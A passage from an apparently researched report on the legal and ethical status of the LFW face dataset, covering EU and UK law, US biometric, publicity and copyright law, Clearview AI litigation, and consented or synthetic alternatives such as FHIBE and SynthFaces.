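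A laboratory that downloads LFW does not break the ban on untargeted scraping, because it isn't scraping anything. The original collection is a less clear case. The Berkeley group saved news pictures without looking for anyone in particular, which seems untargeted, and LFW's creators turned them into a searchable collection of named faces. Anyone who repeated this with modern tools would at least have to consider whether the ban applied.

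They would have several possible defences. The ban covers only AI systems, so a simple download script might fall outside it. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines also exclude collections used to train or test models when the people in them are not identified. A dataset with names on the files would have difficulty qualifying for this last exclusion, so future dataset makers have another reason to leave names out.

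Targeted collection is not covered. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of permitted practices include using a picture to search for one individual's face. Anyone who took LFW's list of names and searched for more pictures of each person could make a similar argument, although this would expose those people more than LFW does. The searches for "baby" and "kid" that produced LFW+ are harder to classify, because they targeted an age group and included whoever appeared.

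The Future of Privacy Forum identifies another possible gap, which is that the ban stops people from building or expanding these databases but does not seem to stop police from using an existing one. The GDPR is broader. According to the guidelines, untargeted scraping to build a face recognition database generally has no legal basis under it, and people who post pictures on social media have not consented to being in such a database. By that reasoning, people have certainly not consented just because Reuters photographed them.

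### Action against Clearview AI

The actions against the American company Clearview AI best show how European regulators treat scraped faces. Italy fined the company €20 million in February 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. France fined it another €20 million that October, and the Dutch regulator announced a fine of about €30 million in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the regulators found Clearview had no lawful basis for processing the data, used sensitive data unlawfully, and failed to respect people's rights to see and erase their data.

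In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview replied that British law did not apply to it, and the parties have disputed this since.

The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the company collects and stores pictures. Programs visit public web pages and copy the pictures, the page address and any text beside the pictures. Clearview discards pictures without a face, computes an embedding of each face, and stores similar embeddings close together so that searches run quickly. It does not get around passwords or privacy settings. Its own general web crawler respects some websites' requests not to be crawled, but outside contractors supply Clearview with pictures from crawlers that ignore such requests.

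A laboratory that computes embeddings for LFW and saves them with the names has carried out the same process as Clearview on a tiny scale. The regulators' findings about Clearview are therefore strong evidence that "the pictures were already public" is not a defence under the GDPR. They are much weaker evidence about the penalty a laboratory might face, because Clearview holds tens of billions of pictures, keeps adding more, and sells searches to customers who want to identify strangers.

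The British case has mainly been about jurisdiction. Clearview had no office in Britain, and its British customers had only used the service in a trial that ended in March 2020, after 721 searches. A company with no European office can still come under the GDPR if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing related to such monitoring, but held that the law did not apply because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies.

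The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that a private company is not exempt from the law just because it serves foreign governments. It also interpreted monitoring broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count, even if nobody is watching, when someone, possibly another organisation, may later use the data to profile people. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law, which no British tribunal has yet ruled on.

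Clearview then obtained permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026) describes three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. The article relies on a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports the company's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

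The outcome of the appeal could affect copies of LFW held outside Europe. On the Upper Tribunal's wide reading of monitoring, a foreign company that added LFW's faces to a search engine could be subject to British law in its handling of data about people in Britain. A foreign university that only stores the dataset probably would not be, because a handful of pictures from 2003 reveals little about anyone's behaviour and the university has no plan to profile them. If the Court of Appeal narrows the meaning of monitoring, British law might not apply to the search engine either.

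### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify anyone from it, even if someone else could.

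White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that amendment and kept the existing definition when it agreed its position in October 2026. The Council would add standards for pseudonymised data and clarify the lawful basis for using personal data to train AI. It would also allow some use of sensitive data, with safeguards, for biometric verification and AI training.

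The proposed definition would have made little difference to ordinary copies of LFW, which have people's names on the files. It might have helped a laboratory whose copy had numbers instead of names, though the laboratory could still have found the names in a few minutes. The rules on AI training could matter more to developers. Their effect on LFW would depend on the final wording, especially on whether they cover datasets whose purpose is recognising faces or only sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident.

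The Council's position is not law, and negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own. In *Ranking* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. Parliament does not seem to have voted by early December, so the existing GDPR still applies in full.

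A companion law, which is easy to confuse with this one, has already passed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June to a separate omnibus that amends the AI Act. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It also changes several deadlines. The published summary lists no change to the ban on scraping faces.

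## Biometric privacy, publicity and copyright law in the United States

Congress has never passed a general data protection law like the EU's GDPR, and the federal rules on research exempt most studies of public photographs. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, as it did with IntelliVision, but this gives people in a test set such as LFW no right to have their faces deleted. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, left the rules on face search to legislators and pointed to a privacy bill in Congress as a sign that the debate continues.

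The rights of a person pictured in LFW depend mostly on state law, so they vary with where she lives, where the developer works and what the developer does with her picture. A few states regulate measurements of people's faces. Many more recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness. Copyright is federal, but it belongs to the photographer or the agency rather than the person pictured. No American court seems to have applied any of these laws to LFW.

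### Photographs and face geometry in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, is the state law behind most of the large American lawsuits over faces. It took effect in October 2008, about a year after LFW's release.

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry". It also protects "biometric information", meaning anything based on an identifier and used to identify someone. The definition of an identifier explicitly excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as hair colour. A company in Chicago that only stores LFW's pictures therefore holds nothing that BIPA covers. Labels for race or hair colour also seem to fall outside the law, although European law treats a racial label as sensitive.

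Technology companies have argued that the exclusion for photographs still protects them when they measure the faces, because BIPA also excludes information derived from photographs. Federal trial judges in Illinois have rejected this. In *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (Northern District of Illinois, 2017), a woman complained that Google had made a template of her face from photographs. The judge held that the template was a scan of face geometry and therefore a biometric identifier, while the exclusion for derived information applies only to BIPA's other category, biometric information. Nothing in BIPA limits face scans to those taken directly from a person. The judge's reading seems better, since almost every face scan starts with some kind of image, and a company could otherwise escape the law by taking a photograph first.

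Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it will collect the identifier, why, and how long it will keep and use it. It must then get a written release, which the person can sign electronically. Posing for a news photographer does not meet any of these requirements. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell the data, even with the person's consent.

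BIPA applies to individuals as well as companies and, unlike the GDPR, has no exemption for hobbyists at home. It exempts state and local government agencies, which probably covers public universities in Illinois. It also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal banking law, and since 2022 several federal judges have applied that exemption to private universities because they handle student loans. BIPA may therefore largely exempt the Illinois laboratories most likely to use LFW.

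People can sue under BIPA without waiting for a regulator and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court had allowed claims for every scan, but legislators overturned that ruling in 2024, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision that applies the amendment to lawsuits already under way in 2024. A developer who negligently ran one person's picture through the same program 100 times might once have owed that person $100,000, and would now owe at most $1,000. The amendment limits claims over disclosures only when they go to the same recipient, so someone who sent face measurements to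 100 laboratories might still face 100 claims from one person.

### When a list of numbers can identify someone

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found his face in each one, cropped and straightened it, and computed a list of numbers called a face signature. To suggest whom to tag, it compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends, then deleted the signature within a fraction of a second.

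Zellmer sued under BIPA. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from total strangers. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It reasoned that because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, it must cover people who are not customers. The ruling matters for LFW because hardly anyone in the dataset has dealt with the developers who use it.

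Zellmer still lost because the judges held that a scan of face geometry counts as an identifier only if it can identify someone, and that on the evidence before them Facebook's signatures could not. A Facebook product manager had stated that nobody could work backwards from the numbers in a signature to a person. Zellmer answered that the signatures could predict age and sex, but millions of people share the same age and sex, and the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

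The ruling would help few users of LFW. A developer who computes embeddings for LFW and saves them next to people's names has made a record that can plainly identify them. A program that computes an embedding, records whether two pictures match and then deletes the numbers is closer to what Facebook did. The claim that such numbers cannot be reversed is hard to reconcile with later experiments that rebuilt recognisable faces from embeddings, although those attacks need a stored embedding and Facebook kept none of Zellmer's.

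*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports a ruling of 30 September 2026 on Apple's Photos app, which sorts a user's pictures by person. Apple accepts that it did not get written consent from anyone in Illinois. The judge dismissed the claims based only on cropped pictures of faces. She left open, as questions of fact, whether the app's 128-number "faceprints" are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person. Every file in LFW is a cropped picture of a face, so the dismissal supports the view that storing the dataset is lawful in Illinois. The case may still settle the open questions, which matter to anyone who computes embeddings from LFW.

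### IBM's Diversity in Faces

The closest American parallel to a lawsuit over LFW concerns Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM was distributing by early 2019. Its pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released about 100 million photographs that people had uploaded over the previous ten years.

Face recognition systems were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and IBM's researchers hoped to give others a way to check how varied their own datasets were. They applied ten methods of describing a face to a million of the Flickr photographs. These methods covered distances between features, areas, ratios, symmetry, contrast, skin colour, estimated age and sex, people's subjective judgments, and pose. The plaintiffs who later sued alleged that IBM had located 68 points on each face, and that anyone could trace each picture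 back to its Flickr account.

IBM controlled its dataset more carefully than LFW's creators did. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (Western District of Washington, 2022), applicants had to fill in a questionnaire and promise to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone. An IBM researcher then emailed them a temporary link.

Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents with Flickr accounts, brought the lawsuits. The dataset included at least 61 of Vance's nearly 19,000 public pictures and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. Each man appeared in at least one of these pictures, but many showed other people. Janecyk photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names, so they were even less likely than the plaintiffs to learn that IBM had measured their faces.

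The first federal suit against IBM dates from 24 January 2020, according to *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. IBM argued that BIPA excludes photographs and that Illinois law could not govern work done in New York. In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), a judge in the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument about photographs, following the reasoning in the Google case, and said the argument about location needed evidence. He dismissed two of the seven claims on technical grounds and let the rest continue.

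The parties agreed to end the case before any court decided whether IBM had broken the law. IBM might well have won because of where the work took place. Evidence in the Microsoft case showed that IBM's researchers had worked in Yorktown Heights, New York, and stored the data on servers in Poughkeepsie.

Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Two people working with Microsoft had downloaded it in February 2019. One was a contractor who needed pictures to test a face recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of buying, a use that is hard to reconcile with a promise of non-commercial research. He decided the pictures didn't look enough like passport photographs. The other was an intern studying how people judge similar faces with help from a program. She gave up after looking through the pictures for about half an hour because she needed several of each person.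 Both said they had no interest in IBM's face measurements.

Microsoft won in October 2022. BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, because legislators did not clearly say that it should, so Vance and Janecyk had to show that the events happened "primarily and substantially in Illinois". They lived there, and the photographs had been taken and uploaded there, but other organisations had collected and measured the faces, and the downloads were in Washington and New York. Encrypted fragments of the files might have reached a data centre in Chicago, but the judge thought that link too slight, and the rule on consent covers acquiring data, not storing it. He also rejected a claim that Microsoft had unfairly profited, because there was no evidence that it had gained anything from the dataset.

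The case also shows how hard it is to trace a copy. The two men could demand documents and question employees, but neither they nor Microsoft could establish where the contractor had kept his copy.

The same judge ruled for Amazon on the same day in the Western District of Washington case *Vance v. Amazon.com Inc* (2022). Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* describes similar reasoning in that ruling. It also lists Google among the winners, which is out of date. According to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*, Vance and Janecyk revised their complaint against Google, the court dismissed only part of it, and the two sides then settled.

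| Company | How the Diversity in Faces case ended |
|---|---|
| IBM | Most claims survived in 2020; both sides later agreed to end the case |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft | Judgment for the company, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for the company, October 2022 |
| Google | Dismissed in March 2024, revived in part, later settled on undisclosed terms |

An Illinois resident in LFW who sued a Seattle company for testing on the dataset would probably meet the same obstacle. The company would have measured the faces itself, so it could not hold someone else responsible for that, but it would have done nothing in Illinois. A company with an office or many customers in the state would be easier to sue.

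### The Clearview AI settlement

People across the country sued Clearview AI after the *New York Times* reported on its face search engine in January 2020. A judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the Illinois claims on grounds of location. The plaintiffs had alleged that Clearview had contracts with hundreds of public and private bodies in the state.

Two separate settlements followed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reached the first in May 2022. It permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, as the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric* explains. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. The company still sells searches to government agencies. The European regulators described earlier ordered deletion, which neither American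 settlement requires.

The second settlement, which no longer stands, covered everyone in the United States whose face is in the database. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. If only 1% of Illinois's roughly 12.7 million residents had each won BIPA's minimum of $1,000, Clearview would have owed $127 million, more than half of its estimated value of $225 million. Lawyers for the class instead accepted a payment that was due if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange and equal to 23% of the company, or about $52 million on that estimate. Otherwise they could claim a share of its revenue.

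Payments would have depended on where people lived, although Clearview had treated their faces in the same way. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval of this settlement and sent the case back to the trial court. The judges objected that everyone who had agreed to the split on behalf of the class came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get a single share. They did not object to unequal shares in themselves, since BIPA gives Illinois residents much stronger claims.

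Two members of the class had also complained that the deal would turn victims into shareholders who profit when Clearview grows. The judges accepted that the arrangement was unusual but thought it could be fair, given the risk that the company would go bankrupt and pay nothing. They called the nationwide claim of unfair profit "speculative", partly because the rules on such claims differ by state. Most Americans in LFW would have to rely on such a claim against a company that used their faces.

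### Texas and pictures found online

Texas has its own biometric law, which legislators amended effective 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may capture a "record of hand or face geometry" for a commercial purpose without first telling the person and getting their consent. The consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $25,000 for each violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its face recognition.

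The amendment addresses scraped pictures by providing that a person has not been informed and has not consented "based solely on the existence of an image" online, unless that person made the image public. This rule clearly favours the people pictured in LFW, because news agencies and Yahoo published the photographs. Its effect is less clear for someone who posts a selfie. That person loses the protection, but the text does not state that posting amounts to consent, so a company would still have to argue that it does.

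The same amendment exempts most AI developers. The law does not apply to training, processing or storage involved in "developing, training, evaluating" or offering AI systems, unless somebody uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A company in Austin that trains a smile detector on LFW's faces is therefore not bound by the rule about online pictures. The exemption also covers systems meant to prevent fraud, improve security or investigate crime, which are among the main reasons for buying face recognition.

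Whether a company may test face verification on LFW depends on how judges read the condition about identifying people. The company could call the test an evaluation, but the attorney general could reply that the product exists to identify people and that the exemption ends when a customer starts to use it. If the company keeps embeddings made for training and later uses them in a product outside the exemption, the storage and deletion rules and the penalties apply.

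George W. Bush, who lives in Dallas, appears in 530 of LFW's pictures. If a company put them all in a commercial search engine without permission, the maximum penalty under Texas's biometric privacy law would be $25,000 if each person counts as one violation, or $13.25 million if each picture does. The statute does not specify which.

The Texas Legislature also barred government agencies from building or using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from pictures gathered online, without consent. But the ban applies only where gathering the data would infringe a right the person already has, so it may add little to existing law.

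### The subject's likeness and the agency's photograph

The biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas don't give people control over a photograph if no one has measured the face in it. To control the photograph itself, a person in LFW would have to rely on the right of publicity, which varies by state. In California, people can sue for at least $750, plus any profits from the use, when someone knowingly uses their name, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The law exempts news, which protects the news agencies.

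A research group that tests a model on LFW's 6,000 pairs of photos and publishes the score is not using anyone's face to sell anything. A company that advertises its score probably isn't either, because customers see only a number. If the company put two LFW photos of an actor in its brochure, the actor would have an ordinary right-of-publicity claim. People who are not famous can also sue, but they would find it harder to show that their face increased sales.

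Lawyers in the Clearview case tried to extend these laws to face search, using statutes from California, New York and Virginia. The trial judge called the claims "novel and untested", and the Seventh Circuit agreed, since none of the laws was written for biometric data. Because the parties tried to settle, no court has yet decided whether the claims would succeed.

Copyright law can also block a publicity claim. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two former college basketball players sued over a website that sold downloads of photographs of them. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their claims, holding that they were trying to control the distribution of the photographs, which is a matter for federal copyright law. A publicity claim against the distribution of copies of LFW might fail for the same reason.

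The agency that owns the copyright has much more power over those copies. It can object to anyone who reproduces or distributes its picture and send a takedown notice to a site such as Kaggle. The woman in the picture can do neither unless she took it herself. Copyright in a staff photographer's picture from 2003 lasts until the end of 2098, by which time almost everyone in LFW will have died. But the agency has no duty to use its rights for her benefit, and could license her picture to a face recognition company.

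No agency seems to have sued over LFW. Winning damages from the University of Massachusetts would have been difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that states are generally immune from claims for copyright damages. Copyright also protects a photographer's choices, such as framing and lighting, but not facts about the person photographed. An embedding is closer to a set of facts, so an agency would have a better claim over the copying needed to compute it than over the embedding itself.

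| Use | What the person pictured could challenge | What the news agency could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Research benchmark | Usually nothing under publicity law | Copying and sharing the files, subject to fair use |
| Commercial product | Her name or face in advertising or on goods | Copies made to train or test the product, subject to fair use |
| Generated likeness | Commercial use of a recognisable likeness, depending on the state | An output that reproduces the photograph, but not a new picture of the same face |

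### Fair use and AI training

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Most of these factors favor researchers who use LFW, because they use the photographs to test software rather than to report the news, and a 250-pixel crop of a face is no substitute for an agency photograph. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument for the thumbnails in Google's search results.

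Three 2025 rulings by trial judges address AI training on text. In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Thomson Reuters also owns the news agency that supplied some of LFW's photographs. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training language models on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors had offered little evidence of lost sales. He added that many developers would probably lose if plaintiffs presented better evidence.

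By this reasoning, a face recognition company would have a fairly good defence for training on news photographs, since its product does not compete with them. The defence would be weaker for a company whose image generator produces pictures that newspapers might buy instead. Agencies can also argue that unpaid copying may cost them fees, because they now sell licences to AI developers, although judges disagree about whether that loss should count. The *Bartz* ruling adds another risk, because the source of a copy can matter. LFW's creators started from pictures on a public news site, whereas a company today would probably download an unlicensed collection from a third-party mirror. Appeals courts could change any of these conclusions.

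None of these cases dealt with the people described in the books or shown in a picture. The person pictured has no part in the outcome, whether an agency loses on fair use and the developer may go on using the photograph, or the agency wins and can sell the developer a licence.

### Generated likenesses

An image generator can turn one LFW photograph into new pictures of the same person in new settings. The photo agency would have little copyright claim over such a picture if it copies the face but not the photograph. The person's claim depends on the state and on how somebody uses the picture. Tennessee, for example, extended its publicity law in 2024 to cover AI imitations of people's voices and allowed lawsuits against companies whose tools mainly produce unauthorised likenesses.

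The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover fakes that aren't intimate.

A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for news, commentary and satire. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025. It had not become law by the end of that year, and its prospects in late 2026 are unclear. It would cover few existing uses of LFW, because embeddings and accuracy scores are not replicas of anyone.

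## Consented, synthetic and obscured faces as alternatives

The law gives most people in LFW little say over their pictures, so their privacy depends largely on whether researchers have alternatives. Researchers could use photographs of people who agreed to take part, pictures of people who do not exist, or photographs with the faces blurred. None of these can replace LFW for every purpose, and some still depend on scraped faces.

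### Casual Conversations

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published two collections of videos of paid participants. According to Facebook's *Casual Conversations dataset* page, the first has over 45,000 videos of 3,011 people in the United States and is meant for testing models that developers have already trained. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a more varied successor, with 26,467 videos of 5,567 people, almost as many people as LFW has, in seven countries including Brazil and Vietnam. Participants in the second collection read aloud from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* or answered one of five set questions.

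The participants reported their own age, gender and any disability, and could leave any of these blank. Trained annotators judged skin tone and voice pitch. Participants may withdraw their data at any time, and Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) page gives an email address for removal requests. But Meta would not say how much it paid participants, according to Popular Science's *Meta attempts a new, more ‘inclusive’ AI training dataset*.

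Developers may train models on the second collection, but not on its labels for age, gender, disability or physical attributes, a restriction that LFW's creators did not set. For example, a company could use the videos to improve a speech recogniser, but not to train a program to guess who is disabled.

A researcher could build a face verification test from Casual Conversations by pairing frames from different videos of the same person. The test would be easy because most participants face the camera indoors and show only their head and shoulders.

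### How Sony recruited people for FHIBE

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is closer to what LFW offers. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Companies that recruit online workers found the participants, who could each send up to ten pictures, including old ones. Participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the consent form. To avoid making participants feel rushed, Sony told the companies not to reward people for recruiting others and not to help anyone sign up.

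The form covered publication of the pictures and the processing of biometric data. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony also warned participants about deepfakes and catfishing, in which someone uses another person's pictures to pose as them online. Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Washington and Texas, probably because of those states' privacy laws. This was cautious, since Illinois and Texas both allow companies to measure faces with consent.

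| | LFW | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,749 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 13,233 photographs | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Consent | None | Yes | Yes, on a form designed to meet the GDPR |
| Payment | None | Undisclosed amount | At least the local minimum wage |
| Training models | No terms against it | Allowed, but not on some labels | Only to detect or reduce bias |
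| Withdrawal | No procedure | At any time, by email | At any time, by email or website |

The median person pictured in FHIBE earned 12 times the minimum wage for their time. Sony collected 28,703 pictures for about $308,500 and spent another $450,000 on checking, legal work and a data platform. If that $450,000 stayed fixed, a dataset with as many people as LFW would cost about $1.3 million, excluding researchers' salaries, which is more than the small group that made LFW could have afforded.

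Paying people also attracted fraud. Some participants seem to have sent in pictures of strangers, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that higher pay for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, encouraged this. They removed 3,848 pictures because the sender might not have been the person shown and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms, which together made up a third of the pictures the project had collected.

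Some doubtful pictures probably remain. The researchers searched online for the pictures of 400 people chosen at random from those left after these checks. They found pictures of 14 people and removed those people from the dataset. At the same rate, 3.5%, about 55 of the roughly 1,600 other people would also have pictures online. Finding a picture online does not prove fraud, since people post pictures of themselves, but a few people may be in FHIBE without knowing it. They would need the same right to removal as everyone else.

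### Withdrawal and a change of licence

People who withdraw from FHIBE keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag describe a withdrawal process that should take no more than 30 days. Sony checks the person's identity, removes their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and emails all registered users to delete the old one. Where possible, it substitutes a picture of someone similar so that the dataset stays about as useful. Withdrawal cannot undo publications or software that others have already produced with the pictures.

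In October 2026, Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Under Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), everyone who had downloaded FHIBE from the old site lost their licence and had to delete their copies, though they can register again on the new platform. Sony cannot check that every copy was deleted, so some will survive. But it knows who downloaded the dataset and has a contract to enforce, while LFW's creators had only an optional mailing list.

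### Which LFW tasks the consented sets can serve

FHIBE suits LFW's main task, face verification. Xiang and colleagues tested three well-known recognisers on 15,474 pairs of images showing the same person and about 4.9 million showing different people. They paired strangers who used the same pronouns and had similar skin colour, who are harder to tell apart than the people in LFW's random pairs. The pairs are not independent, since each face appears in hundreds of them, but they allow a much better estimate of rare false matches than LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs.

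All three recognisers were less accurate for people who use "she/her". The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more in that group. A developer who knows this can make a recogniser less sensitive to hair instead of scraping more pictures of women.

Two of the three recognisers were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset Microsoft withdrew in 2019. Unlike the people in the test, those in the training data had not agreed to take part.

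Sony's terms for FHIBE exclude much of what people do with LFW. The datasheet, which predates the new licence, bars users from training ordinary models, inferring anyone's race or gender, and testing tools for emotion recognition or law enforcement. These rules protect the participants, but they can also hinder criticism. Sony's researchers used FHIBE to show that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, often misjudged the gender of people whose hairstyles did not fit the stereotype. An outside researcher might hesitate to repeat that test under a ban on inferring gender.

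The pictures in FHIBE are less varied than those on the web, because people tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets. The dataset has nobody under 18, few older people and far too few faces to test large-gallery search realistically.

### How a generator invents a person

An image generator can easily draw a face that belongs to nobody. Recognisers need many pictures of the same person, so the generator also has to draw the invented face from other angles and in other light. One common solution is to keep the face's embedding fixed while changing everything else, which should make all the pictures look like one person.

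Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, describe a recent example. Their embeddings all have length 1, so each one is a point on a sphere with many dimensions. Most points on the sphere do not correspond to a convincing face. The researchers therefore trained a network, ID-Flow, to move a random point to a region where real faces lie. For each training example they joined a random point to the embedding of a real face by the shortest path along the sphere. The network v learned which way to move at each point eₜ on the path, by minimising

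‖v(eₜ, c) − deₜ/dt‖²,

averaged over many paths. Here deₜ/dt is the true direction and speed of travel, and c stands for labels of age, race and gender. After training, the researchers could request an equal number of invented people for each label.

A second model, Arc2Face, generated a face for each embedding. The group discarded pictures with visible faults or the wrong apparent age, race or gender, and removed some of the faces that were too alike. Two more generators then placed each remaining person in about ten different scenes. The finished dataset contains 150,000 pictures of 15,000 invented people and is meant mainly for training other image generators.

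Older methods of making synthetic faces include generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Some developers instead build a 3D head and render images of it, which keeps the person's identity consistent across images but can be expensive. One study put the cost at $7,200 per 100,000 images.

With any method, the pictures of one person have to vary enough for a recogniser to learn from them. If they vary too much, they stop looking like the same person, and the recogniser learns from false labels.

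### Accuracy after training on synthetic faces

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 synthetic datasets and compares recognisers trained on them with one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a scraped dataset from 2014. The table gives their average accuracy over five standard tests.

| Training data | Faces | Can researchers get it? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariFace | Synthetic | No | 95.67% |
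| VIGFace | Synthetic | No | 94.91% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | Not from its makers | 94.70% |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic | Yes | 93.52% |
| CemiFace | Synthetic | Yes | 93.22% |

The best synthetic datasets outperform CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, but their makers have not released them. A researcher who switched from CASIA-WebFace to Vec2Face, the best public synthetic dataset, would get about 22% more errors. Even that result takes 15 million Vec2Face images, compared with half a million in CASIA-WebFace.

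CASIA-WebFace is also an easy baseline for synthetic datasets because it is small by current standards. WebFace260M, a later scraped collection, has about 500 times as many pictures. In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's comparison, the recogniser trained on real faces clearly beat the one trained on synthetic faces. Synthetic faces are good enough for a lot of research, but a company that wants the highest accuracy still has a reason to prefer real ones.

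### The real faces behind invented ones

Most synthetic face generators learn from photographs of people who never consented, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues go too far when they conclude that synthetic datasets eliminate "consent violations". Of the 25 datasets in their review, 23 involve a GAN or a diffusion model, both of which learn to turn random noise into pictures. These models normally need thousands or millions of example faces, which most developers have taken from the web. They do list ethical sourcing as a requirement, and recommend using either no real faces or only those of people who consented.

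SynthFaces depends on data from real people through two models, ID-Flow and Arc2Face. Karpukhin and colleagues trained ID-Flow on about 50,000 embeddings from three collections of real faces, including FFHQ, which consists of photographs from Flickr. Arc2Face was trained mostly on WebFace42M, another large scraped dataset, which its makers no longer distribute. The people in SynthFaces are invented and have no privacy to lose, but creating them relied on data from thousands of real people who were not asked.

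Researchers also still use real faces to test models trained on synthetic ones. The usual five tests include LFW and two variants that show its people at other ages and angles. Borsukiewicz and colleagues want synthetic tests as well, but acknowledge that these are less reliable so far. Better synthetic training data could therefore keep LFW in use for years.

### Measuring leakage

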